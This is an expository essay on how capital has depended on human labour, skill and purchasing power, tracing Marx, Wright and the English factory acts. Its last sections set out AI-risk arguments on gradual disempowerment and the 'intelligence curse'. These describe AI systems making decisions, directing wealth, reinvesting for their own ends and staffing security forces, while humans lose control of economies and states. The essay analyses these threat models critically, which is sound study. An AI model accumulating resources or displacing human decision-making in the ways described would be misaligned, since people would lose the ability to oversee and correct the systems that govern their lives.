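# Capital's dependence on human workers and consumers, and what full automation would change

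## What it means for capital to rule people and still need them

In a capitalist economy, private owners hold most of the factories, land, machines and money that production requires, and most other people make a living by working for them. This gives the owners great power over everyone else. But the owners have needed other people to do the work, to know how to do it and to buy much of what is produced. Social theorists have disputed since the nineteenth century how far that need restrains the owners. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now take up the question too, because machines that could do all human work might end that need while leaving the owners' power in place.

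### Capital and wage labour

Capital is wealth that someone invests to get more wealth. The word also covers the owners and firms that act for it. A house is wealth to the family that lives in it, and becomes capital when a landlord buys it for the rent. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, that an asset becomes capital when investors give it a money value today because they expect it to make money later. Cordelli points to the American rust belt in the 1980s, where plants could stop being capital while their buildings and machines were still there.

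People who own no capital mostly live by wage labour. Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867), still the starting point for much of this debate, describes the wage worker as free in a double sense. Unlike slaves, workers own their capacity to work and may sell it to whom they like, but they are also "free" of anything else to sell. Someone who wants to live by selling boots needs leather, tools and enough food to last until the boots sell. A person with none of these can sell only their working time.

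The philosopher Søren Mau (2021), in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, contrasts the wage worker's position with the medieval peasant's. Peasants had access to land and tools and could feed themselves, so a lord who wanted their labour had to use or threaten force. An employer can leave a job unfilled and wait, because people without property who refuse all work lose their means of living. Marx called this pressure the "mute compulsion" of economic relations. Mau treats it as a kind of power distinct from both violence and ideology, because it works on people's surroundings instead of their bodies or beliefs. Police and courts still back it with force by protecting property. Workers can leave any one employer, but they still have to work for another. Savings, relatives and welfare benefits ease this pressure but do not remove it for most people.

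### Why owners are not free either

Competition puts the owners under pressure as well. Marx's *Capital Volume One* gives an example in old English money, with twelve pence to the shilling. A workshop makes 12 articles a day. Materials and wear cost sixpence an article, or six shillings in all, and the day's labour costs five shillings. The articles sell at a shilling each, so the owner takes in twelve shillings and keeps one. An owner who paid six shillings for the labour would keep nothing. Then one owner finds a method that makes 24 articles a day for the same wages. This owner's costs rise to seventeen shillings. To sell the larger output, the owner cuts the price to tenpence, takes in twenty shillings and keeps three. On the same figures, a rival who matches the price but keeps the old method takes in ten shillings against costs of eleven, and loses a shilling a day. So the rivals have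 to switch too. Once competition has brought the price down to ninepence, each owner is back to a profit of one shilling a day, if wages have not moved.

Abstract domination is compulsion by market competition, which binds owners as well as workers and which no person commands. An owner's character therefore matters less than one might expect. In a passage quoted in a study guide from the political group In Defence of Marxism, Marx wrote that the ruin of workers' health does not depend on "the will, either good or bad, of the individual capitalist". Philosophers disagree about whether "domination" is the right word. Samuel Arnold, in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, argues that capitalists do dominate workers, because market pressure makes them use their power against workers' interests, and that this remains true even where everyone receives an unconditional income. Nicholas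 Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, finds collective power in capitalism but no group that acts jointly. Cordelli rejects impersonal domination as incoherent, since domination requires a will, and says instead that people under capitalism have lost joint control of their future. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Mau, Arnold and Cordelli all describe owners whom competition pushes to act against workers, whatever the owners want. The strength of that pressure varies, and a firm with few rivals can treat its workers better than the workshops Marx described could.

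### Effort, skill and purchasing power

Capital's dependence on people has three parts, and a person may matter to capital in one of these ways and not in the others.

Employers depend on workers' effort because the wage contract buys a capacity to work, and, as Marx noted, the work itself comes later. When the contract starts, how hard and how carefully the worker will work is still open. A single firm therefore needs the cooperation of its workforce, but rarely that of any particular person. Where many people are out of work, it can dismiss one and hire another, and Mau, following Marx, counts this ease of replacement among the main sources of discipline at work. Firms as a whole cannot replace their workers, because there is no other working population to hire. A worker, likewise, can leave one employer but not all of them. States need people's effort too, since they tax it. *Gradual Disempowerment*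 (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence without a sudden takeover, argues that a state living mainly off taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens had representation.

A firm that depends on skill depends on particular people. If only one engineer at a plant understands the control system, the plant cannot replace that engineer with just any applicant. Firms have good reason to reduce this dependence, and one way is to split a craft into simple steps. In Mau's account of Marx, workers who know only one step can no longer make anything alone, so their labour is useful only inside an employer's workshop. Such a factory may need as many workers as before, but it can replace any one of them. Firms as a whole depend on the supply of skilled workers. A firm that pays for training may lose the trained worker to a competitor,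 which is one reason states run schools. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they believe machines will take over the task, so the supply can shrink before any machine has taken it over.

Marx wrote in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, that each capitalist wants to pay his own workers as little as possible but wants other capitalists' workers to spend lavishly. A single firm can have both, but all firms together cannot, because one firm's wage bill is part of another's sales. Even so, workers' spending was never enough to buy everything firms produce. The workshop above pays five shillings in wages and sells goods for twelve, so its workers could not buy a day's output even if they bought nothing else. Marx took the general point from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that if workers could buy everything they made,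 there would be no profit in employing them. The remaining demand has to come from elsewhere, such as owners' own consumption, other firms' orders for machines and materials, or foreign trade. Consumer spending in the United States is around 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), according to Kulveit and colleagues, but that figure includes spending by shareholders and pensioners, so it overstates how much firms rely on wages. The state depends on purchasing power mostly indirectly, because its tax receipts collapse when sales do.

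### Limits and levers

Capital's need for people can restrain it even if no one intends that. Marx observed that if wages fall below the cost of food, fuel and housing, people's capacity to work survives only in a crippled condition. Wages therefore have to let workers live decently enough this year if they are to be fit for work next year. The same mechanism operates among consumers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which reaches the drinker through farmers, shippers and baristas who are mostly earning a living and have no plan to please that drinker. They use the term "implicit alignment" for the tendency of institutions to serve people because the institutions cannot run without them.

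A lever, by contrast, is something people use on purpose, such as a strike, a boycott, a vote or a regulation. Using a lever requires people to notice a problem and act together, while an unintended limit requires neither and lasts as long as the need does. But levers also depend on need. A strike hurts a firm because it needs the work, and a boycott hurts because it needs the sales. Votes and laws depend on need less directly.

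A limit on all firms together may also fail to restrain any one of them. A mill that wears out its workers in ten years can hire new ones, while the damage to the working population falls on every employer. The In Defence of Marxism guide says that capital does not consider the worker's health and length of life "unless society forces it to do so". On that account, an unintended limit protected workers poorly until someone also intervened deliberately.

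### Labour share and full automation

The labour share is the part of national income or output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 53.0 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, and still 63.9 percent at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. These figures cover nonfarm business, which makes up about three quarters of the US economy. Kulveit and colleagues measure the share across the whole of GDP and describe it as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. The levels of the two measures are not comparable, but the recent fall in the business series is a reason to be cautious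 about calling the labour share stable.

The labour share measures how much of output workers receive, not how much capital needs them. If every worker in the country stayed at home, output would collapse whether the share was 65 percent or 53 percent. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output in nonfarm business rose 2.3 percent and hours worked rose 0.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. American firms were using about as much human labour as a year earlier and paying workers a smaller share of output.

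Full automation means that machines can do every productive task at lower cost than people. Cost is part of the definition because a robot that can pick fruit but costs more than a human picker won't replace the picker. The definition covers every task because, if machines undercut people at ninety-nine tasks in a hundred, people may still be busy, and perhaps well paid, doing the hundredth.

Automation so far has been partial. Kulveit and colleagues give the examples of weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, where machines took over a narrow task and people moved to others, often more complex ones. Calculators did the sums, but people still decided which sums were worth doing. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could come to do both, and could compete with people across nearly all mental work. Full automation would also include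 physical work, so by definition it would end capital's dependence on human effort and skill. Its effect on purchasing power is less clear, because people can also get money from shares, rents or the state, none of which counts in the labour share.

### Four views and where they part

In his account of exploitation, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright argues that owners who live off other people's work have to keep those people alive and somewhat willing to work, and that people whose work nobody wants lack this protection. Kulveit and colleagues, among other writers on AI risk, apply this idea to humanity as a whole. They argue that economies and states have served people largely because they could not run without them, and that AI may end that dependence. A third view, from within Marxism, is that capital cannot outlive human labour, because only labour creates the new value that profit comes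 from. In Marx's example, a workshop that doubles its output still creates only six shillings of new value for each day's work. A fourth view, common among economists, is that employers will still want human workers even when machines are very capable.

Wright and the AI-risk writers both assume that people gained something from being needed. That is open to dispute, since slave owners needed slaves, and much of what workers gained may have come from organising and voting. The economists and the AI-risk writers disagree most sharply about whether people will stay needed, which depends on how close machines come to full automation and whether buyers will still want some things from a human being. Whether capital needs human customers is also disputed. If firms can grow by selling to one another and to a few rich owners, the loss of wages will not slow automation. Otherwise, each firm that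 replaces its workers helps shrink the market for all. The last disagreement is about whether votes, a share in ownership or payments from the state could protect people who can no longer threaten to stop work.

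## The view that needing workers limits what capital can do to them

Erik Olin Wright, who worked in the Marxist tradition, argued that owners must keep their workers alive and somewhat willing to work. His argument relies mostly on one part of a definition of exploitation.

### Exploitation and oppression without exploitation

Wright (2004), in *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, says that one group exploits another when three conditions hold together. First, the exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off (the "inverse interdependent welfare principle"). Second, this relation depends on the exploiters excluding the exploited from some productive resource, such as land or machinery (the "exclusion principle"). Third, the exclusion benefits the exploiters because it lets them take what the exploited produce (the "appropriation principle").

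Suppose a landowner fences off fields that forty families used to farm. The landowner gains by excluding the families, who lose their living, so the case has the link between welfare and exclusion that Wright requires. If the landowner then hires the families to grow wheat there and keeps part of the crop, the landowner also appropriates the product of their work, and Wright would call this exploitation. If the landowner instead puts sheep on the fields and hires two shepherds, the other families are at least as badly off, but nobody is living off their work. Wright calls their situation nonexploitative economic oppression.

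The wheat grower would lose income if the families died or moved away, but the sheep farmer would not. Wright wrote in a 1994 essay that nonexploitative oppressors "would be happy if the oppressed simply disappeared" (quoted in Peschanski, 2012, *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory*).

In *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents*, Wright accepts that workers who are exploited in this sense are still better off with a wage contract than without one, as are their employers. He repeats a remark attributed to the economist Joan Robinson, that the one thing worse for workers than being exploited is not being exploited. He compares their position with what it would be under a different distribution of property, using a test from the economist John Roemer that asks whether workers would be better off, and capitalists worse off, if workers could leave with an equal share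 of the capital. Wright rejected Marx's theory of value, and the definition does not depend on it. It requires only that owners end up with things that other people's effort produced.

### The settler comparison

Wright's main historical example is how European settlers treated indigenous peoples in South Africa and North America. In both places settlers grew richer by driving indigenous people off the land. In South Africa they then relied on the same people's labour, at first as tenant farmers and farm hands and later in the mines, but in North America they mostly did not. Wright argues that settlers in North America could therefore respond to Native American resistance with genocide without losing workers they needed.

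Wright finds a trace of this in a nineteenth-century American saying, which he calls abhorrent, that the only good Indian was a dead one. No one says this of workers or slaves, because dead ones produce nothing, though an employer may think that the only good worker is an obedient one. Wright adds that the saying was meant for other settlers, some of whom may have had moral qualms. Owners who need cooperation must also persuade the people they exploit, so he expects the ideas they spread to allow some room for those people's interests.

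The sociologist Aage Sørensen questioned what the appropriation condition added. He argued that the settlers in North America had created opposed interests and a violent conflict, whether or not they used anyone's labour. Wright replied that the condition doesn't matter for whether two groups have opposed interests, but it does matter for how the conflict goes, because exploiters have to keep dealing with the people they exploit.

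Wright's comparison shows how the absence of a need for workers can remove one obstacle to mass killing, but not how large that obstacle was. He contrasts a group that settlers put to work with a group that they killed or drove away. White South Africans did not treat their workers well, and Wright does not say they did. The two places also differed in that settlers in North America came to outnumber the indigenous population, while white South Africans remained a minority and would have found extermination harder whatever they wanted. Wright uses the two cases to illustrate a mechanism and does not try to separate these causes.

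Peschanski objects that the line between needed and unneeded people is less sharp than Wright makes it. Marx called the unemployed an industrial reserve army, and thought that capitalism constantly produces one. Employers take no labour from the unemployed, but the unemployed still affect exploitation because they compete for the jobs that others hold. This is a fair correction to Wright's picture of the oppressed as superfluous, but having this effect gives the unemployed only weak protection. Employers benefit from unemployed people only while they also employ others, and they benefit most when the unemployed are desperate.

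### Control over effort

Wright thinks that exploitation gives the exploited some power as well as some protection. He writes that people are "conscious agents, not robots", and they always keep some control over how hard they work. A weaver can slow down, let flaws pass or fail to mention that a loom is about to break. Owners respond with supervisors, surveillance and penalties, all of which cost money, and Wright considers the ability to impose these costs a form of power.

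Employers can also pay for effort directly. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, discusses what economists call efficiency wages, which are higher than needed to fill the job. A worker who earns more than other firms would pay has something to lose if caught idling. Suppose a foreman who watches ten workers costs 150 a day. If paying each worker an extra 10 a day gets the same effort without the foreman, the firm spends 100 and saves 50. Firms may also offer promotion ladders that tie workers' hopes to the company. Wright expects owners to mix coercion and consent according to what each costs, and to rely much more on repression where they do not need anyone's effort.

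Workers can have this power without a union or any other coordination, but it depends on their effort being hard to observe. If a firm finds a cheap way to record what each worker does, its workers lose some of this power, even though the firm needs their work as much as before. A long queue of applicants also weakens it.

### Structural and associational power

Wright distinguishes two broad sources of workers' power. Structural power "results simply from the location of workers within the economic system". Associational power comes from organisations that workers form, such as unions, parties and works councils.

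*The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) describes how the sociologist Beverly Silver divided structural power into marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live for a while without a wage. They use it mainly by changing jobs or letting an employer worry that they will. Workplace bargaining power comes from a worker's position in production. A few people who stop work at one point on an assembly line or in a port can halt the work of thousands. They don't need to be highly skilled, and they can act without a union.

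Organisation adds to both. A docker who walks out alone loses a job, but if all the dockers walk out together they close the port, and a union with a strike fund can keep it closed for longer. A union can also time a stoppage for the week when it will hurt most. Schmalz and colleagues write that associational power can compensate for a lack of structural power "without fully replacing it". For example, even a large union has little leverage in a plant that the firm already plans to close.

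Schmalz and colleagues write that employers respond to both kinds of power by moving production elsewhere, reorganising it and cutting the number of workers it requires. They attribute the decline of American and most European unions since the 1970s to plant relocations and mass unemployment, which weakened workers' structural power. Between 1980 and 2000 the share of workers in unions fell from 20.9 to 11.9 percent in the United States, and from 18.3 to 7 percent in France. Relocation also gave new workplace power to workers in some of the countries that received the plants, including China and Mexico.

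### A bargaining example

A machine that can do a worker's job limits the pay the worker can ask for. If a worker adds 200 a day to a firm's income, after the cost of materials, and could earn 80 a day elsewhere, the worker will not accept less than 80. The firm will not pay more than 200, or more than it would pay for a machine that does the same job.

If the machine costs 300 a day, the firm would lose money by using it, so its only alternative to hiring the worker is to leave the work undone. It would pay up to 200, and any wage between 80 and 200 leaves both sides better off than no deal. If the price of the machine falls to 120, the firm will pay the worker no more than that. If it falls to 40, the firm will pay no more than 40. Since the worker will not take less than 80, they cannot agree on a wage.

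| Cost of the machine per day | Least the worker will accept | Most the firm will pay | Wage if they split the gap evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 | 200 | 140 |
| 120 | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | none |

When the machine costs 120, the firm does not buy it. The same worker still adds 200 a day, but the wage drops from 140 to 100, or from 70 to 50 percent of what the work adds. A substitute can therefore weaken workers well before it replaces any of them, without changing the number of jobs.

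The even split is only an assumption. More generally, the wage is f + b(c − f), where f is the least the worker will accept, c is the most the firm will pay, and b is the worker's share of the gap between them. Associational power can raise b. If a union wins three quarters of the gap, the wage is 170 when the machine costs 300 and 110 when it costs 120. When the machine costs 40, there is no gap to divide, so a higher b does not help.

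The substitute can also be another person. If someone out of work would do the job for 90, the most the firm will pay falls to 90, which is how the reserve army lowers the wages of people who have jobs. Unions can counter this by getting everyone, employed or not, to refuse the work below an agreed rate. This doesn't work when the substitute is a machine, because only a law, such as a tax or a ban, could raise its price to the firm.

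The 80 that the worker could earn elsewhere can also change, because it depends on other employers. If they can all get a machine for 40 that does the same work, none of them will offer 80. A worker replaced by one firm can look for a job at another, but this helps little when every firm is replacing the same kind of worker.

### How employers reduce their need for skill

Firms can reduce their need for skilled workers without using machines. In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* that dividing up a job lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each step requires. Suppose a job takes eight hours, of which two require a skilled worker at 30 an hour and six could be done by anyone at 10 an hour. One skilled worker doing the whole job costs 240. If the employer splits the job, the skilled and simple hours cost 60 each, for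 a total of 120. The employer still needs eight hours of human work but needs three quarters fewer skilled hours.

*Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) made this principle central to its account of twentieth-century work. Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued that managers had set out to collect the knowledge that craft workers carried in their heads, so that managers and engineers could plan the work and workers would carry out their instructions. Managers did this partly to make labour cheaper and partly to gain control, since a manager who does not know how long a job should take has to accept the worker's word for it.

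In the bargaining example, deskilling lowers both ends of the range. The firm will not pay as much because more people can do the job, and the worker will accept less because someone who knows only one step of it is worth less to other employers. Braverman's account is therefore a problem for the view that capital's need for workers is a fixed fact that protects them. Employers can choose how much they depend on particular workers, and they have a reason to look for ways to depend less on those who are expensive or hard to replace.

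They do not always succeed. Adler's *Marx machines and skill* cites a reading of Marx on the growth of white-collar work that offers a more complex picture alongside the thesis of general deskilling. New machinery often requires new skills from the people who design, set up and repair it. The assembly line took most of the craft out of making a car, which made each worker easier to replace, but it also tied thousands of simple jobs together, which made each stoppage more expensive. Schmalz and colleagues note that it allowed individual workers to interrupt production almost at the touch of a button.

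### Marx on the working day

Marx's chapter on the working day in *Capital* is an early discussion of whether capital's need for workers protects them. He thought that on the whole it did not, though he first gives an argument that it might. Overwork shortens workers' lives, so somebody has to raise and feed their replacements sooner, just as a machine that wears out quickly costs more per year. Marx writes that capital's own interest would therefore seem to favor a working day of normal length.

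But a mill owner does not pay that cost as long as new people keep arriving. The economist John Elliott Cairnes had written that slave owners lose their reason to spare a slave when they can easily buy another. Marx says the English labour market worked the same way, with Ireland and the farming counties supplying the people. Pottery was among the trades that killed workers youngest, yet the industry, which had employed at most 20,000 people in 1785, had no shortage of potters in the 1860s. When cotton manufacturers ran short of workers in 1834, they asked the Poor Law Commissioners, who oversaw relief for the poor, to send them the surplus population of the countryside. When they ran short again in 1860, they found almost no recruits left in the countryside and asked for children from the workhouses.

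Owners who disliked these conditions could not easily change them alone. In 1863, 26 firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's work. They wrote that they deplored the evils of the trade, but that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. Some years later, the mill owners of Blackburn agreed to work shorter hours while cotton was expensive. The wealthier firms used this period to expand at the small firms' expense. The small owners then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and offered them money for the campaign.

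Parliament spent half a century trying to impose a limit on working hours. It passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 created a working system of limits for textile mills. Children under 13 could work up to eight hours a day and young people up to 18 could work twelve, at any time within a fifteen-hour factory day. Mill owners responded by moving them in and out in relays, so that inspectors could not tell how long anyone had worked. An Act of 1844 tried to end the relays by counting everyone's hours from the time the first child or young person started, according to a public clock. It also limited women to twelve hours a day. In 1847 Parliament cut the limit for women and young people to ten hours from May 1848.

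Marx reports that owners fought the ten-hour law by cutting wages at least 25 percent wherever they could around the time it took effect, then collecting petitions from workers for its repeal. The factory inspector Leonard Horner had 10,270 men in 181 factories questioned, and about 70 percent preferred ten hours. Many men on longer hours told the inspectors they would rather work ten for less money, but that if they refused the longer hours, "others would immediately get their places". Owners also went back to using relays, and local magistrates, some of them mill owners, acquitted them. One magistrate, a cotton-mill owner named Eskrigge, sat on the bench that acquitted another owner of using a relay scheme Eskrigge had devised, and then introduced the scheme in his own mill. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in one.

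In February 1850 a high court ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act did not forbid the relays. Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire held threatening meetings, and inspectors warned the government that class hostility had become dangerous. Some owners were also unhappy, because the law now differed between districts and rivals in large towns could evade it more easily. A compromise that August set the working day for women and young people between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals, leaving ten and a half hours of work on weekdays and seven and a half on Saturdays. In 1853 Parliament applied the same six-to-six limits to children, and after 1860 it extended the Acts to bleaching, lace, pottery and other trades.

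### Whether need was the limit

Marx was hostile to the mill owners, but he took much of his evidence from official inspectors. If his account is broadly right, the need for workers cannot by itself explain the shorter day, because the mills needed workers just as much in 1825, when the law went unenforced, as in 1853. By 1853, workers had organised around the demand for ten hours and had found allies. The manufacturers had promised them the ten-hour law in return for support against the Corn Laws, the duties that kept bread expensive. The landowning Tories then helped to pass it in revenge for the repeal of those duties. When workers lost ground, as they did after Chartism, the mass movement for the vote, failed in 1848, owners broke the law openly even though they still needed workers to run their looms.

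The mills' need for workers still affected how the law worked. The Act of 1844 did not limit the hours of grown men, but in most mills the men could not work without the women and children beside them, so the men's workday fell to twelve hours too. The meetings of 1850 alarmed the government partly because the people at them kept the country's largest export industry running. The mills prospered after the Acts took effect, and the owners eventually pointed with some pride to the contrast between their factories and the trades that were still unregulated.

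Wright offers an explanation for that change of heart. He argues that workers' associational power at first hurts capitalists, but that beyond some threshold more of it can help them, because well-organised workers can solve problems that competing firms cannot solve for themselves, such as training and wage restraint. His curve is a theoretical model, which he illustrates but does not test systematically. The 26 pottery firms fit it fairly well, since they wanted a limit that they could not set. Most of the cotton masters discovered the advantage only after they had lost. Wright also says that capitalists do best when workers are thoroughly disorganised, which would explain why so few of them willingly accept organised workers.

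This view combines two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that owners will not destroy a whole population whose work they depend on. The settler comparison gives this some support, and even Marx's mill owners, who used up workers at a terrible rate, looked for more of them. The second is that owners will treat workers decently because they need them. On Marx's evidence, this happened only when workers were organised enough to take advantage of being needed and Parliament was willing to act.

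The causes of later losses are harder to identify. According to Monthly Review's *An Exchange*, popular power weakens "not because capital no longer depends on labor in the abstract" but because the organisations that made use of this dependence decay. Schmalz and colleagues attribute more of the decline to lost structural power. These accounts are closer than they look, because a firm that moves its plant abroad still depends on labour, as the first holds, but its former workers have lost their power over it. An American car worker who competes with a worker in Mexico is in much the same position as the worker in the example when the machine costs 120. Organising can win back some of what the American worker has lost, provided that it includes the Mexican worker too.

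## The view that AI would end this limit for humanity as a whole

A carmaker that moves a plant to Mexico still has to hire people there. Several writers on AI risk ask what would happen if machines could do the work in both countries. In the best-known answer, a paper published in January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could gradually remove the need for human labour and thought, and that people could then lose control of economies, states and cultures even if no machine tried to seize power.

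### The six claims

The argument has six parts:

1. Large social systems such as markets and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
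4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of control in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If several systems drift at once, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Explicit alignment works through actions such as voting and boycotts, while implicit alignment requires no decision by anyone. For example, a government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will shoot, and one funded by income tax needs people healthy enough to earn. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. They expect explicit control to weaken along with implicit alignment, since much of that control depends on what people earn or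 can withhold.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a forum post that makes a similar case, illustrates the claim about harmful rewards. The post notes that a factory will often pollute a river if doing so saves money, and that one that holds back may lose out to competitors. At present, a manager who fishes in the river might object, or an employee might tell the newspapers, but a factory that runs on AI has fewer people who could do either. Lobbying could link the systems if firms that profit from AI pay for campaigns against rules that would slow it down, and then profit more.

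The history of the English mills fits poorly with the first two claims, because implicit alignment did little for the mill workers without explicit alignment. But it gives some support to the third, since the workers' threats had influence partly because the mills could not run without their labor.

### The economic case

The economic part of the argument uses the two figures given earlier: US consumer spending of around 70 percent of GDP and a labour share of around 60 percent. Firms make what people will pay for, and most people can pay because firms need their work. If firms stop needing that work, people also lose the money that now lets them influence what firms make.

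The figures measure how much money passes through wages, but not who would have it after full automation. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. Full automation then triples output to 300 and cuts wages to nothing. Owners now get all 300, so people as a whole have three times as much as before. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He writes that if machines earn no wages, all income will be capital income, which will go to the humans who own the capital. He accepts that these owners would be a small fraction of humanity.

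The argument therefore needs a further step to get from workers losing their income to everyone losing control. Davidson suggests two possibilities. The law might let AI systems own property and keep what they earn. Or people might remain the owners while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about production and spending, but badly from the owners' point of view.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to adopt AI, which bear mostly on the second route. The most important is competition. A firm whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets its AI act alone, so firms have a reason to give up control as well as labour. AI is also easier to expand than a workforce, because training a human expert takes years, while a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing. Regulation lags behind the technology and leaves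 gaps that favour machines over employees. And as firms and workers stop investing in human skills, people become less able to compete with the machines, even before the machines are fully ready. The last three pressures explain well why a firm would replace its workers, but less well why its owners would give up control of it.

Some loss of control might begin while most people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. The market will favour those teams if they are more efficient, even if their work fits human values less well than the work of people without AI.

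### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence over the economy shrinks while they keep getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably meet their own needs.

A made-up example shows how one could lead to the other. Suppose people direct half of an economy's wealth and AI systems direct the other half. The human half grows by 15 percent a year because people spend part of the returns on themselves. The AI systems reinvest all of their returns, so their half grows by 20 percent.

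| Years | Human-directed wealth, compared with the start | Human-directed share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 16 times | 30% |
| 50 | 1,084 times | 11% |

After fifty years people are over a thousand times richer and direct about a ninth of the economy. If they want only goods that machines can make in any quantity, they have lost little besides influence. But the supply of land is fixed, so if its price rises in line with total wealth, people who could once have bought half the land can now buy 11 percent of it, and the food that grows on it becomes harder to afford. Energy and raw materials are in between, since producers can expand supply up to a point. Whether the relative loss becomes an absolute one therefore depends on how much of what people need is in fixed supply and whether the gap in growth rates lasts for decades.

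In the most extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle in an industrial farm, living inside a system they cannot influence. They also claim that this loss of influence would be permanent, which is harder to establish than a loss that later generations could reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By this standard, people could be disempowered even if they were numerous and rich, and officials could keep their titles after losing their influence. The analysis adds that depending on AI does not by itself lead to permanent disempowerment.

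### States that live off AI

A state that taxes wages has a financial interest in whether its people can work, and it would lose that interest if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live off oil, whose record is mixed. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated and free citizens to compete economically and in war.

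AI could also give a state less to fear from its citizens. If machines can do the work of soldiers and police, a government no longer has to worry that its own forces will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to contain a revolution. This assumption matters because fear of revolt is one reason a state that doesn't need its people's taxes might still look after them.

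### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and because people can threaten the organisations' hold on power, by voting or by revolt. States build schools and roads partly because educated and mobile citizens pay more tax. Technology firms offered free meals and laundry because they could not easily replace their engineers.

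Once AI can do the same work for less, these investments stop paying off. Drago and Laine expect firms to dismiss people and states to cut public spending. To the common objection that people will always want some human services, such as teaching, they reply that parents may well still prefer a human teacher, but a state that expects no return from educated citizens has no economic reason to pay for the school. This reply works best for services that states or employers fund. Parents with another source of income could still pay for a teacher themselves.

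Drago and Laine suggest watching the make-up of state revenue for signs that the curse has begun. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. They would see a rise towards the proportions that some states now get from oil as a warning sign. Drago and Laine also expect the effect to be stronger than in oil states, because oil states need some people to pump the oil and run the ministries, while AI and robots could do both. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

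The two arguments differ over who loses. Drago and Laine describe power moving from most people to a few: the companies that build AI, the owners of land, energy and data centres, and the states that tax them. In their account, this small group does very well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the people at the top may lose control too, because competition forces them to hand their decisions to machines. The difference is smaller than it seems, since Drago and Laine say only that humans will probably control the powerful organisations "at least for a while". It still affects which remedies would work. Wider ownership of AI would help if the danger is a small elite, but if owners cannot keep control of AI, owning a share would not give people control either.

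### What changes from Wright's argument

Both arguments share the central idea of Wright's account of nonexploitative oppression, that people are in more danger when those with power over them do not need them. They differ from his account on who is affected and who gains.

| | Who is no longer needed | Who gains | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | A people driven off its land | Those who took the land | Deliberate exclusion |
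| Drago and Laine | Most people | Owners of AI and the states that tax them | Investing in people stops paying |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Nearly everyone, perhaps including owners | Possibly no human group | Competition between firms and between states |

The intelligence curse fits Wright's definition fairly well, because a group of owners gains from controlling resources that others cannot use. The most extreme form of gradual disempowerment fits the definition badly. Wright's oppressors are better off because the oppressed are worse off, and if the owners lose as well, no person is the oppressor. This is closer to abstract domination, the compulsion by competition that Marx described, except that the owners no longer profit from obeying it.

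The size of the group that is no longer needed also matters. Settlers in North America had no use for indigenous labour, but they still depended on one another as farmers, soldiers and customers. Wright thought the sayings they used to justify killing were aimed at fellow settlers who might have had doubts. A ruler with a machine army would not need to persuade such people.

In other ways, humanity as a whole is better placed than the victims in Wright's examples were. The people firms would no longer need include voters, police officers, judges and the owners' relatives. They would start with most of the world's formal rights, while the settlers' victims had few rights that the settlers' courts would enforce. Wright's examples also involve two peoples already in conflict over land, so they are weak evidence of how a society treats its own members when their work loses its value.

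### Does less need mean worse treatment?

The argument that institutions will treat people worse once they need them less depends on two further assumptions. The first is that nothing else will be strong enough to make institutions serve people. The second is that competition will penalise institutions that continue to serve people anyway.

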